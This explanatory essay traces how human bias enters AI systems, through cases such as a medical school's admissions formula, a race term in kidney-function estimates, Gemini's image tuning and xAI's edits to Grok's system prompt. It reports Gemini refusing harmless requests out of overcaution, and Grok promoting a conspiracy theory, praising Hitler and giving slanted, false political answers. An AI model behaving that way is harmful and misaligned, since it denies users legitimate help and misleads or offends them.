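# How human biases enter AI systems through designers' rules and through learning from data and users

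## What bias means and the two routes it takes

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic departure of its outputs from a stated standard, such as equal treatment, accuracy or political balance. It usually starts with people and reaches the system by one of two routes. People may write it into a formula, instruction or principle that the system follows, or the system may learn it from examples, ratings or conversations with its users. Documented cases range from a medical school's admissions program in the 1980s to chatbots in 2026.

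### One score, two ways of setting the weights

Take an employer who gives every job applicant a score. The score adds up a few measured features, after multiplying each by a number that fixes how much it counts:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's describe the applicant and the w's are the weights. Suppose x₁ is a score out of ten on a skills test, and x₂ is 1 for anyone who has spent more than a year out of work and 0 for everyone else.

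In the written version, a manager picks the numbers w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. An applicant with a test mark of 8 and no career break scores 8, and an applicant with the same mark and a break scores 6. Somebody judged that career breaks belong in the formula, left other things out, and set the penalty at two points. If most of the applicants with breaks are mothers, the penalty falls mainly on women, although sex appears nowhere in the formula. The break is then a proxy for sex, meaning a measured feature that stands in for another. But anyone who can read the formula can find the −2 and ask why it is there.

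In the fitted version, a program computes the weights instead of a person choosing them. The employer gives it the file of past applicants, with the score y that managers gave each of them by eye, and the program finds the weights that come closest to reproducing those scores. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared gaps, Σ(y − S)². Suppose the file holds four people. Two had a test mark of 8, and the managers gave 8 to the one without a break and 6 to the one with a break. The other two had a mark of 5, and the managers gave 5 to the one without a break and 3 to the one with a break. The weights that reproduce all four scores are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, the same as in the manager's formula. No one typed in the penalty, and the managers may never have noticed that they were applying one. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether a person had chosen the weights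 or a program had fitted them.

People shaped the fitted version too, but earlier and less visibly. They chose the features, the examples and the label, which is the outcome the program learns to predict. Suppose the employer replaces the managers' scores with each employee's sales after a year, marked out of ten. If people with career breaks sell as much as others with the same test mark, the fitted w₂ is 0 and the penalty disappears. But the employer has sales figures only for the people it hired. If the managers never hired anyone with a break, x₂ is 0 in every usable record, and the program cannot compute w₂ from those records.

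The World Economic Forum (2019) gives the example of a bank that has lent less to women and to some minorities. A program that learns from the bank's records may come to rate those groups as worse risks. How that happens depends on what the program is trained to predict. A program trained to predict which applications the loan officers approved will imitate the officers, while one trained to predict who repaid has only a small and unusual sample of borrowers from the groups the officers mostly turned away. In Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases* (2026), the social psychologist William Brady calls any choice of what to optimise a biased decision, since the system will amplify that one thing at the expense of others. Brady is right that the choice carries a value judgement, and that whoever makes it may not share the interests of the people the system scores, though calling every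 such choice biased stretches the word a long way.

People can still be responsible for a bias that nobody wrote into a system. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2020) points out that the learning method, the training data and when a system counts as ready for release are all design decisions, which developers can easily document.

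An explicit rule is a formula, instruction or principle that people wrote down for the system to follow. A learned bias is one the system picked up from examples, ratings or conversations without anyone writing it down. In the example, the −2 is an explicit rule in the written version and a learned bias in the fitted version.

### A chatbot from pretraining to conversation

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning as clear as "two points off for a career break", so nobody could write them by hand. The model's behaviour develops in stages, most of which combine what people write with what the model learns.

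In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, piece by piece, and its weights take on whatever patterns help with that, including patterns in how people write about men, women, foreigners or governments. The rules people write at this stage determine which text gets in: which sites to collect, which languages to include and which pages to throw away. Those rules can also be biased. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, filtered it to remove harmful material. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text, so a model trained on what remained had less of both to learn from. An explicit rule about the data became a learned bias in the model, and reading the rule would not have been enough to predict it.

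Post-training comes next, and shapes how the model answers. People write sample answers, guidelines for the raters who compare answers, and, increasingly, a document of principles, called a model specification or, by the AI company Anthropic, a constitution. The model learns which answers score well by these standards, often through a reward model, a second model that imitates the raters' choices. A written principle is applied less reliably than the −2 in the employer's formula, which took two points off every applicant with a career break. The principle takes effect only as far as training has moved the model's weights towards it, and Murray-Rust and colleagues report that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

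The system prompt is the closest thing a chatbot has to an explicit rule. It is text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, and the developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Most companies keep their system prompts secret, but outsiders have recovered some, which contain statements of identity and values as well as instructions about safety and style. The prompt's effect also depends on post-training, in which the model learned to treat such text as instructions and to interpret vague ones, so two models can respond quite differently to the same sentence.

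Web search and memory also add material while the chatbot is in use, without changing its weights. For search, people write the ranking rules and decide which sources the system may use. The results go into the model's input alongside the user's question, so an answer can pick up the slant of a page the developer has never seen. Memory is a store of notes about a user that the system adds to the start of later conversations. The developer writes the rule for what to keep, and the user supplies the content. A chatbot that has stored a user's political views may slant its next answer to suit them. This is a learned bias under the definition above, though it exists only for that user and nobody would find it by examining the model.

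Bias can also enter through the conversation itself, when the user asks for a persona, supplies a premise or keeps pushing for an answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit by Bućan and colleagues. An audit puts controlled inputs to a system and compares the outputs, and this one used the political compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The framing of the context explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. One audit with one questionnaire is not much to generalise from, but if the figure is even roughly right, claims about a model's politics largely describe the model together with a particular prompt.

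Developers may also collect users' conversations and ratings and use them in the next round of post-training, so what users typed or approved can affect the weights of a later version.

### Two classifications of where bias comes from

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), written long before today's AI systems, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum counted a system as biased only if it discriminated both systematically and unfairly. This definition excluded random errors and systematic errors that treated nobody unfairly. They sorted biases by the point at which they arise.

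Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design a system, and it exists before any code is written. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of an automated loan advisor that marks applicants down for living in poor or high-crime neighbourhoods. Here the bias enters through a rule that someone wrote into the program. In the World Economic Forum's bank example, the same prejudice could enter through old lending records, without anyone writing such a rule.

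Technical bias comes from the design itself. "Bias in Computer Systems" gives the hypothetical example of a database that matches organ donors with patients and lists the candidates over several screens. If doctors tend to favour the names on the first screen, patients on later screens lose out because of the display's size. This belongs mostly to the written route, since people wrote the code that orders and shows the names. Fitting a model to data can also introduce technical bias. Least squares counts every past case equally, so a group with few cases in the data has little influence on the weights, and the formula may serve that group badly even if no past decision about it was unfair.

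Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances are no longer those the designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum described a flight-booking system that ranks journeys on a single airline above journeys that involve changing airlines. This does no harm among domestic carriers, but once foreign carriers join, the rule pushes them down the list because their passengers often have to change to a domestic airline. Unlike this fixed rule, a learning system can also change along with its users. Quartz described a Google demonstration in which the company asked people to draw a shoe. They drew men's shoes, so the system did not learn that high heels were also shoes. Google called this interaction bias.

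Bryson proposed a different list in a blog post of July 2017, and it turns on intention. Bryson, in *There Is No AI Ethics The Human Origins of Machine Prejudice*, labels the sources implicit, accidental and deliberate, and pairs each with a remedy:

| Source | How the bias gets in | Bryson's remedy | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Machine learning absorbs it from ordinary culture | Compensate in the design of the system | Learned |
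| Accidental | Development teams with too little diversity introduce it through ignorance | A more diverse workforce; testing, logging, repeated improvement | Either |
| Deliberate | Someone puts it in on purpose | Audits and regulation | Usually written, sometimes learned |

The last column is not Bryson's, and two of its entries need justifying. According to dcHR.tech's *Fixing Three Sources of Bias in AI*, the blog post put poorly selected training data and poorly reasoned rules under one heading, so carelessness can introduce bias by either route. *Rules to Learn By* (2018) takes from Bryson the example of facial recognition that works badly on dark skin, which a team will miss if no one thinks to test for it. The obvious way to introduce deliberate bias is to write it into the rules, but the World Economic Forum notes that a prejudiced person could also select training data to shut people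 out, and no line of the resulting program would reveal the prejudice. Whether a bias was written as a rule or learned from data therefore doesn't show whether it was intended.

Neither Bryson's list nor Friedman and Nissenbaum's has a clear place for an outsider who plants text for a model to learn from or sets out to teach a chatbot abuse. Bryson's deliberate bias comes from the people planning or building the system, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias comes from people using a system in good faith under new conditions. Such outsiders matter a great deal on the learned route, because a system that learns its behaviour from people's words can also learn from hostile people.

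### Biased relative to what?

"Bias is not a bad word," Bryson told an audience at the Chartered Institute for IT, as DataIQ reported. Bryson uses the word for any expectation that comes from regularities in experience, such as the knowledge that most programmers are men. A stereotype is a bias based on a regularity that people do not want to persist, and prejudice is acting on a stereotype, for instance by hiring only men to program. These three terms separate two uses of "bias", as a neutral description and as an accusation. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, had complained that mixing the two confuses the debate about what to do.

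Bryson argues that no algorithm can separate stereotypes from other biases using data alone, because the difference lies in what a society wants to change, and employment records show only what it currently does.

Murray-Rust and colleagues think that this requirement makes the word "bias" unsuitable for most of what language models do. They accept the word for systems that make decisions, where a law, a benchmark or a protected attribute such as race supplies the standard. But when a chatbot helps with an essay or explains a religion, there is no decision to audit and no other output that it clearly should have given, so calling the answer biased doesn't specify what standard it departs from. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, in which 82 per cent gave no working definition of the term.

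They propose asking what position a model's answers come from. "Positionality" is a term from feminist theories of knowledge for the social place from which a person sees and speaks, and they apply it to every stage of making a chatbot. They distinguish the position of the people who build the system, the position those people intend for it, and the position it takes in use. Each model, they argue, learned from a particular collection of text, under particular raters and a particular company's specification, so training on all of human culture would not make its answers come from every position at once. On this view, companies that advertise neutrality are hiding choices that users ought to be able to contest.

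Language models can still be held to standards, though the complaint about missing standards is fair and the 82 per cent is embarrassing. Waters and Honenberger (2024), following Kelly, define a bias as the violation of a symmetry standard. In practice, this means testing whether a change that should make no difference affects the output. In the employer's formula, the change is the career break, and it shifts the output by two points. An auditor can test a chatbot in the same way by submitting one CV under two names, asking one question in two languages, or requesting a poem in praise of each of two politicians. Each test produces the counterfactual output that was supposed to be missing. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that such tests work "in limited situations", but they seem to apply more widely than that suggests, since a great many chatbot requests have an obvious counterpart.

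The objection does show that any charge of bias must name the standard being violated. For a scoring formula, the standard may be that equal qualifications earn equal scores. For a program that allots medical care, it may be that equally sick patients get equal help. For a chatbot that answers questions about a government, it may be that the substance of an answer stays the same whatever language the question is in. Where nobody can name a standard, as with the mood of a short story, calling the output "biased" adds nothing, and it is more useful to ask what perspective the output reflects.

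Naming a standard does not show that it is the right one, and reasonable standards can conflict. If two parties disagree about a fact and one is wrong, a chatbot that presents both claims with equal respect passes a test of political balance but fails a test of accuracy. Correcting the mistaken party would reverse those results. The developer has to choose which standard to follow and cannot settle the question by collecting more training data.

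## Race and sex in written scoring formulas

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London scored its applicants with a formula much like the employer's, and the formula penalised women and people with foreign names. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, wrote the formula and also assessed application forms by hand. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he found reading the forms slow and thought a program could do it more consistently than a panel of colleagues.

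### The admissions program at St George's

The program took over the stage at which the school rejected most applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that about 12 people applied for each of the school's 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those interviewed.

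Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program to match them, according to the 1988 report of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). The program took into account academic performance and whatever else the selectors considered relevant. By 1979, according to Lowry and Macpherson, its scores had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings, and by 1982 it did all the initial selection. The school's administrators took the close match as proof that the program could replace the panel. But the match showed only how well the program reproduced the panel's gradings, and copying a prejudice the selectors shared would have made the match closer.

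The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth and classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum's summary of the Commission's findings, an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average. Nobody outside the school could change these penalties, and an applicant who guessed them could have responded only by lying on the form.

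Collier (2020), a senior lecturer at the school at the time, describes in a blog post how the penalties came to light. In November 1986 Collier walked past an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and asked Evans to set one applicant to male and Caucasian. The applicant scored 19, then 37 when Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian. High scores were bad, so the white man would have got an interview and the non-white woman would not. Franglen then came into the room and, when told that the program was illegal, replied that it used to be worse. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, whereas Collier's screen showed points added, but the gap of 18 matches a penalty of 15 plus a penalty of 3.

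Accounts of what the school knew about the discrimination are hard to reconcile. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised the discrimination internally in 1984, a manager told him to keep it confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff who later reviewed the program did notice that it counted names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and made only a marginal difference, although 15 points is a large difference for someone who would otherwise score 19. Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element. Lowry and Macpherson's summary of the Commission's criticism is probably closest to the truth: many of the staff did not know what was in the program, and those who did know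 failed to report it.

### What the Commission could prove

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission, whose report, published on 25 February 1988, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Collier says the program was used for four years, which would make the upper limit about 240 people. The school tried to contact those who might have suffered and offered places to three. According to Hansard (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The Commission could have served a formal notice against the school but chose not to.

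The discrimination was not visible in the school's overall numbers. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge explains that the school could have this record and still discriminate because applicants whom the program had marked down later got in on their grades through clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places once exam results are out. Of the non-Caucasian students who got in, 37 per cent had come through clearing, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian students.

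The program made the discrimination much easier to prove. A selector who turns down an applicant with a foreign name can always point to something else on the form, so an investigator has to infer the prejudice from hundreds of such decisions. At St George's the penalty was a number in a program, and anyone using it could change one entry and see how the score changed. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its discrimination into code. A later survey supports the claim about other schools. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to the 28 British medical schools in 1990, two years after the Commission's report, and found applicants from ethnic minorities 1.46 times less likely to win a place.

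Legal scholars have classified the case both as bias from designers' rules and as bias learned from data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) presents it as an example of biased training data, with the old admission files as the data. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrast it with present-day machine learning, because the programmer consciously put sex and ethnicity into the program. Their description fits the mechanism better, because Franglen wrote the penalties as an explicit rule, although he took them from other people's decisions, much as a program now does when it learns from past hiring. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias to the system. That may be true on average, but panel members disagree and change their minds, while the program applied the same penalties to every form for as long as it ran.

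### A race term with measurements behind it

Until 2021, doctors across the United States used a formula with an explicit race term, which its makers could defend with data on kidney function. The formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this rate directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, which is too slow for routine care. Doctors instead calculate an estimated rate, or eGFR, from the blood level of creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A higher level usually means weaker kidneys.

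*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, built the 2009 version. The group pooled ten studies, covering more than 8,000 people whose filtration researchers had measured directly, and used regression to find which features predicted it. This is the fitting procedure from the employer's example, with measured kidney function as the label. The result, which *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate* sets out in full, was:

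eGFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

C is the creatinine level. κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. "Min" and "max" mean the smaller and the larger of the two numbers in the brackets.

For a man of 54 with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, C/κ is 4, so the "min" term is 1. The "max" term is 4^−1.209, or about 0.187, and 0.993^54 is about 0.684. Multiplying 141 by both gives 18. If his record lists him as Black, the formula multiplies that by 1.159 to give 20.9.

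In the United States, the difference between 18 and 20.9 affected when a patient could get a new kidney. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to gain waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time raises their priority. The man in the example would be gaining time if his record listed him as white, but not if it listed him as Black. With the race term, he would not reach the threshold until his result without it fell to 17.3. If his eGFR were falling by two points a year, he would start gaining time about 16 months later than if he were listed as white.

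The formula's developers included the race term because Black participants' measured filtration was on average 15.9 per cent higher than that of other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level. Without the term, the formula would have underestimated their kidney function. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the investigators suggested that the difference arose because Black people have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine.

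If muscle is the reason for the adjustment, race is only a crude proxy for it. The formula raises a thin Black patient's estimated kidney function by 15.9 per cent but leaves a white bodybuilder's unchanged. The first objection listed in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* is that humans are genetically a single species. The formula also has only two settings, Black and not Black, and neither is correct for a patient with one Black parent. When the race term overstated a Black patient's kidney function, the patient became less likely to get a referral or a place on the waiting list, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes.

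### Removing the term

Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020 to reconsider the race term, and in 2021 they recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers had refitted the formula without race, which made it less accurate. If two groups differ in measured filtration at the same creatinine level, a single formula for both has to give an estimate somewhere between their values. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, and that the 2009 equation was more accurate for people who are not Black.

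*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* shows how much this choice can change estimates of kidney function for the same people in a multi-ethnic European population. Under the 2009 equation, participants of Ghanaian origin had an average eGFR 3.2 points above that of participants of non-African descent. Without the race term, their average was as much as 10.4 points below. Diagnoses of chronic kidney disease rose among participants of African descent and fell among the rest.

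So the change gave up some accuracy to treat equal blood tests equally. That seems reasonable for transplants, since the old errors delayed care for people who were already badly off. It is less clearly right where an underestimate does harm, such as by leading a doctor to give too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American waiting list, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The *Six-month monitoring report* from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network, counted 6,629 additions to the list in the six months after the ban, compared with 6,605 in the six months before, and found no large change in transplants for Black candidates. The ban applied to new registrations and did not help people already on the list whose waiting time had started late.

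Under a separate policy, the network required every kidney transplant programme, from January 2023, to check its whole waiting list within a year for Black candidates whom the old formula had held back. According to a briefing by the transplant registry SRTR, the programme must document that on some past date the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then counts the patient's waiting time from that date.

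Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected, according to HealthDay's report of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (March 2026). Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Khazanchi works, reports that the average gain was 1.7 years and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 7,484 of the people with corrected times received a kidney during the study, and the transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly. Many of the 7,484 would eventually have had a transplant without the correction, so the increase of 5.3 per 1,000 is a better guide to the policy's effect. That figure comes from comparing rates before and after the change, not from a randomised trial, but the lack of a significant change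 among other patients makes a general increase in transplants a less likely explanation.

The correction also missed people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients who were eligible at one transplant centre:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Waiting time corrected | 109 |
| No laboratory records to prove the date | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
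| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

Some patients had their waiting time restored, gaining between one month and 21 years. Almost as many got no time back because they lacked an old blood test.

### What reading the formula can miss

At St George's and in kidney medicine, people corrected the formula by reading it, objecting to a term and removing it. But in both cases the term had been used for years by people who could see it. Evans typed race and sex into the program as part of the job. HCPLive (2026) reports that before 2021, American laboratories typically printed two kidney results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everybody else. Being able to read a rule helps only if readers think it is wrong and somebody listens to them. The Commission took this into account when it recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what a program contains, and that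 no one person have sole charge of any stage.

Inspection works worst when no term in the formula mentions race. If St George's had deleted the "non-Caucasian" category and instead penalised applicants born abroad, on the ground that doctors need good English, the formula would have looked more respectable and still penalised many of the same people. That ground would also have been false, since Lowry and Macpherson point out that everyone who applied on the standard form would have had a good command of English. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a more elaborate case, in which a company discovers that 90 per cent of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. If the company penalises that combination, most of the people it penalises will have dark skin, but the formula will list only car model, postcode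 and date of birth.

Collier's test would find nothing in a formula like that, because there is no entry for race to switch. An auditor would have to compare how applicants of different races with the same grades fared, which requires a record of their race. The Commission therefore asked for a question on racial origin on the application form, and Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them. The kidney correction also depends on recorded race. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, explains that a transplant programme will not assess a candidate for it if the list records them as white, so one wrong entry can set a patient back by years. Since September 2025 the network has required programmes to have a written procedure for confirming each new candidate's race.

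Removing race from a formula can hurt the group the removal is meant to protect. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) used data from a national sample of American teenagers to predict their college grades, then simulated admissions with and without race in the formula. School test scores predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, so the formula that ignored race ranked Black students in the wrong order. The formula that included race could admit substantially more Black students without lowering the class's average grades. A rule against any mention of race would forbid both that formula and Franglen's.

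Unlike admissions officers, kidney doctors can avoid the dilemma. They can measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level indicates kidney function without any adjustment for race. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine recommends using it more.

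## Developers' instructions to Gemini and Grok

A sentence in a chatbot's system prompt is easy to read, but nobody can calculate its effect in advance, as a doctor could with the race term in the old kidney formula. Two companies saw unexpected effects after releasing their chatbots. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers after Google had tuned it to show a range of people. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler while running on instructions to be blunt and engaging.

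### How one sentence reaches every answer

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, each piece being a word or part of one. At every step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text in its input:

P(next piece | system prompt, conversation so far)

The system picks a piece of text, adds it to the input and repeats the step. Because the system prompt is always part of the input, adding a sentence to it changes the probabilities behind every answer to every user without changing the weights.

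The same words also have more influence in the system prompt than in a user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) tested this with 50 descriptions of demographic groups, based on categories protected by European data-protection law. In every model, putting the description in the system prompt made the model's descriptions of people more biased, and the gap was wider in larger models. When the models ranked people for a share of resources, the system prompt could also move the ranking further from its baseline.

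The size and direction of an instruction's effect are hard to predict because a sentence has no fixed value like the −2 in the employer's formula. Its effect depends on what the model learned to associate with those words in training. If people who announce that they are about to be politically incorrect often go on to insult someone, the phrase will make insults more likely, regardless of what the developer meant. The model also uses each part of its answer as input for the next, so a small change in the first few words can affect the rest.

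An instruction can also have very little effect. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites research in which models stop following their system prompts in long conversations, when given complex instructions, or when playing an assigned personality. Post-training may also have given a model habits that a prompt cannot override.

### Gemini's range of people

Image generators learn stereotypes from the pictures and captions they are trained on. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, measured the result in four generations of Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of generators. They requested pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five neutral phrasings, and classified the 8,000 results with a face-analysis program. In the oldest version, 77 per cent of the people were men. Women make up 74 per cent of American elementary teachers but only 17 per cent of the teachers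 that version 2.1 drew. The usual stereotypes about who does which job would have made most of the teachers women, so the models had also learned to draw men by default.

Google tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. The company's senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Gemini's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan doesn't say whether this tuning changed the model's weights or added words to users' requests. Either way, people at Google decided what the pictures should show instead of leaving it to the training data.

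Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after releasing the feature. By then, users had collected images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people at all, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024).

Raghavan blamed two errors. The tuning did not allow for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, such as those set in a particular culture or period. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

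The missing exception is an ordinary drafting mistake that testing a few historical requests would have revealed. Showing a range of ethnicities is reasonable for pictures of doctors, since no ethnicity is the correct one, but Google applied the same standard to pictures of Vikings, which should be historically accurate. The refusals would have been harder to foresee. Google denied wanting them, and if that is true, the model acquired a bias against one group as a side effect of being trained to be careful.

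Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed. He promised better launch procedures, more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

### What image generators draw now

One cheap remedy for a stereotyped image generator is to add a request for diversity to the prompt. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tried it on five models, with ten pictures for each occupation and each type of prompt. These are their results for Imagen 4.0, a later version of the Google model behind the 2024 pictures:

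| Occupation | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, plain prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Software engineer | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Nurse | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Athlete | 40% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

In several rows the added words replaced one nearly uniform group with another. Ten pictures is a small sample, and Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests, but a change from no women to nine out of ten is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other models responded differently to the same treatment. Grok's image generator went from all-male to all-female chief executives, while in pictures by FLUX.1-dev, an open model, the share of women among chief executives fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

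Without such an instruction, the newest commercial models still have strong defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports a January 2026 audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. It covered 3,200 pictures from four prompts that mentioned no group, such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified about 96 per cent of the people as white, and none of those in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black. Gemini drew women 94 per cent of the time, and GPT Image drew men 71 per cent of the time. GPT Image drew a man in 99 per cent of pictures for "a human being" but in only 27.5 per cent for "someone", though most people would treat the two phrases as interchangeable.

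Two years after Google apologised for showing too wide a range of people, a Google model was producing pictures with hardly any variety. The comparison isn't exact, because the audit used Google's programming interface, and the Gemini app may add its own instructions. The racial labels are also rough, since the skin tones measured in the same Gemini pictures extended well into medium shades.

The problem has not steadily diminished in newer models. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of men rose from 77 per cent in the first two generations to 81 per cent in the third, SDXL, which is among the most widely used, and then fell to 70 per cent in the fourth. The share of people classified as white rose from 57 to 62 per cent over the same four generations.

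How bad these numbers look depends on the standard used. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, criticizes many of them for taking equal representation as the target without justifying it. In Gupta and Brown's audit, between 94 and 100 per cent of the firefighters were men, which is far from an equal split but close to the actual share of American firefighters who are men, 92 per cent. The pictures of scientists fail by either standard, since women appeared in at most 18 per cent of them but hold 48 per cent of American jobs in science.

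### Single employees' edits to Grok

Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. xAI reversed the change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed the instruction on an employee who had come from OpenAI and thought it would help.

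Early on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the prompt again, this time to direct a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, under unrelated posts. One user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and another who asked about a picture of a dog each got a paragraph on attacks on white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. The instruction was in the input for every question, and an apology did not remove it.

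A day later, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this may have been a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly included a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. That would fit the way prompts work, but the evidence for the instruction's wording is Grok's own account of its prompt, and xAI did not confirm that the edit led to the Holocaust answer.

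The company called the edit an unauthorised modification and restored the earlier prompt. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Sixteen hours in July

In June, a Grok answer described right-wing political violence in the United States as deadlier than left-wing violence, and Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media". Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI made an official change to the published prompt, adding instructions for Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

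The New York Times later measured the effect of such changes, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under different system prompts that xAI had used in the past. Under the May prompt, Grok avoided saying which side had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. That is false, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), so the condition about substantiated claims did not prevent a false answer here.

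By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not want the shift to the left. A version of Grok for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that the prompts caused most of the slant, because the reporters could change the prompt and keep everything else the same.

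The praise for Hitler seems to have had a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed it to an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought discarded instructions back into the prompt of the bot that replies on X. They remained in force for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline.

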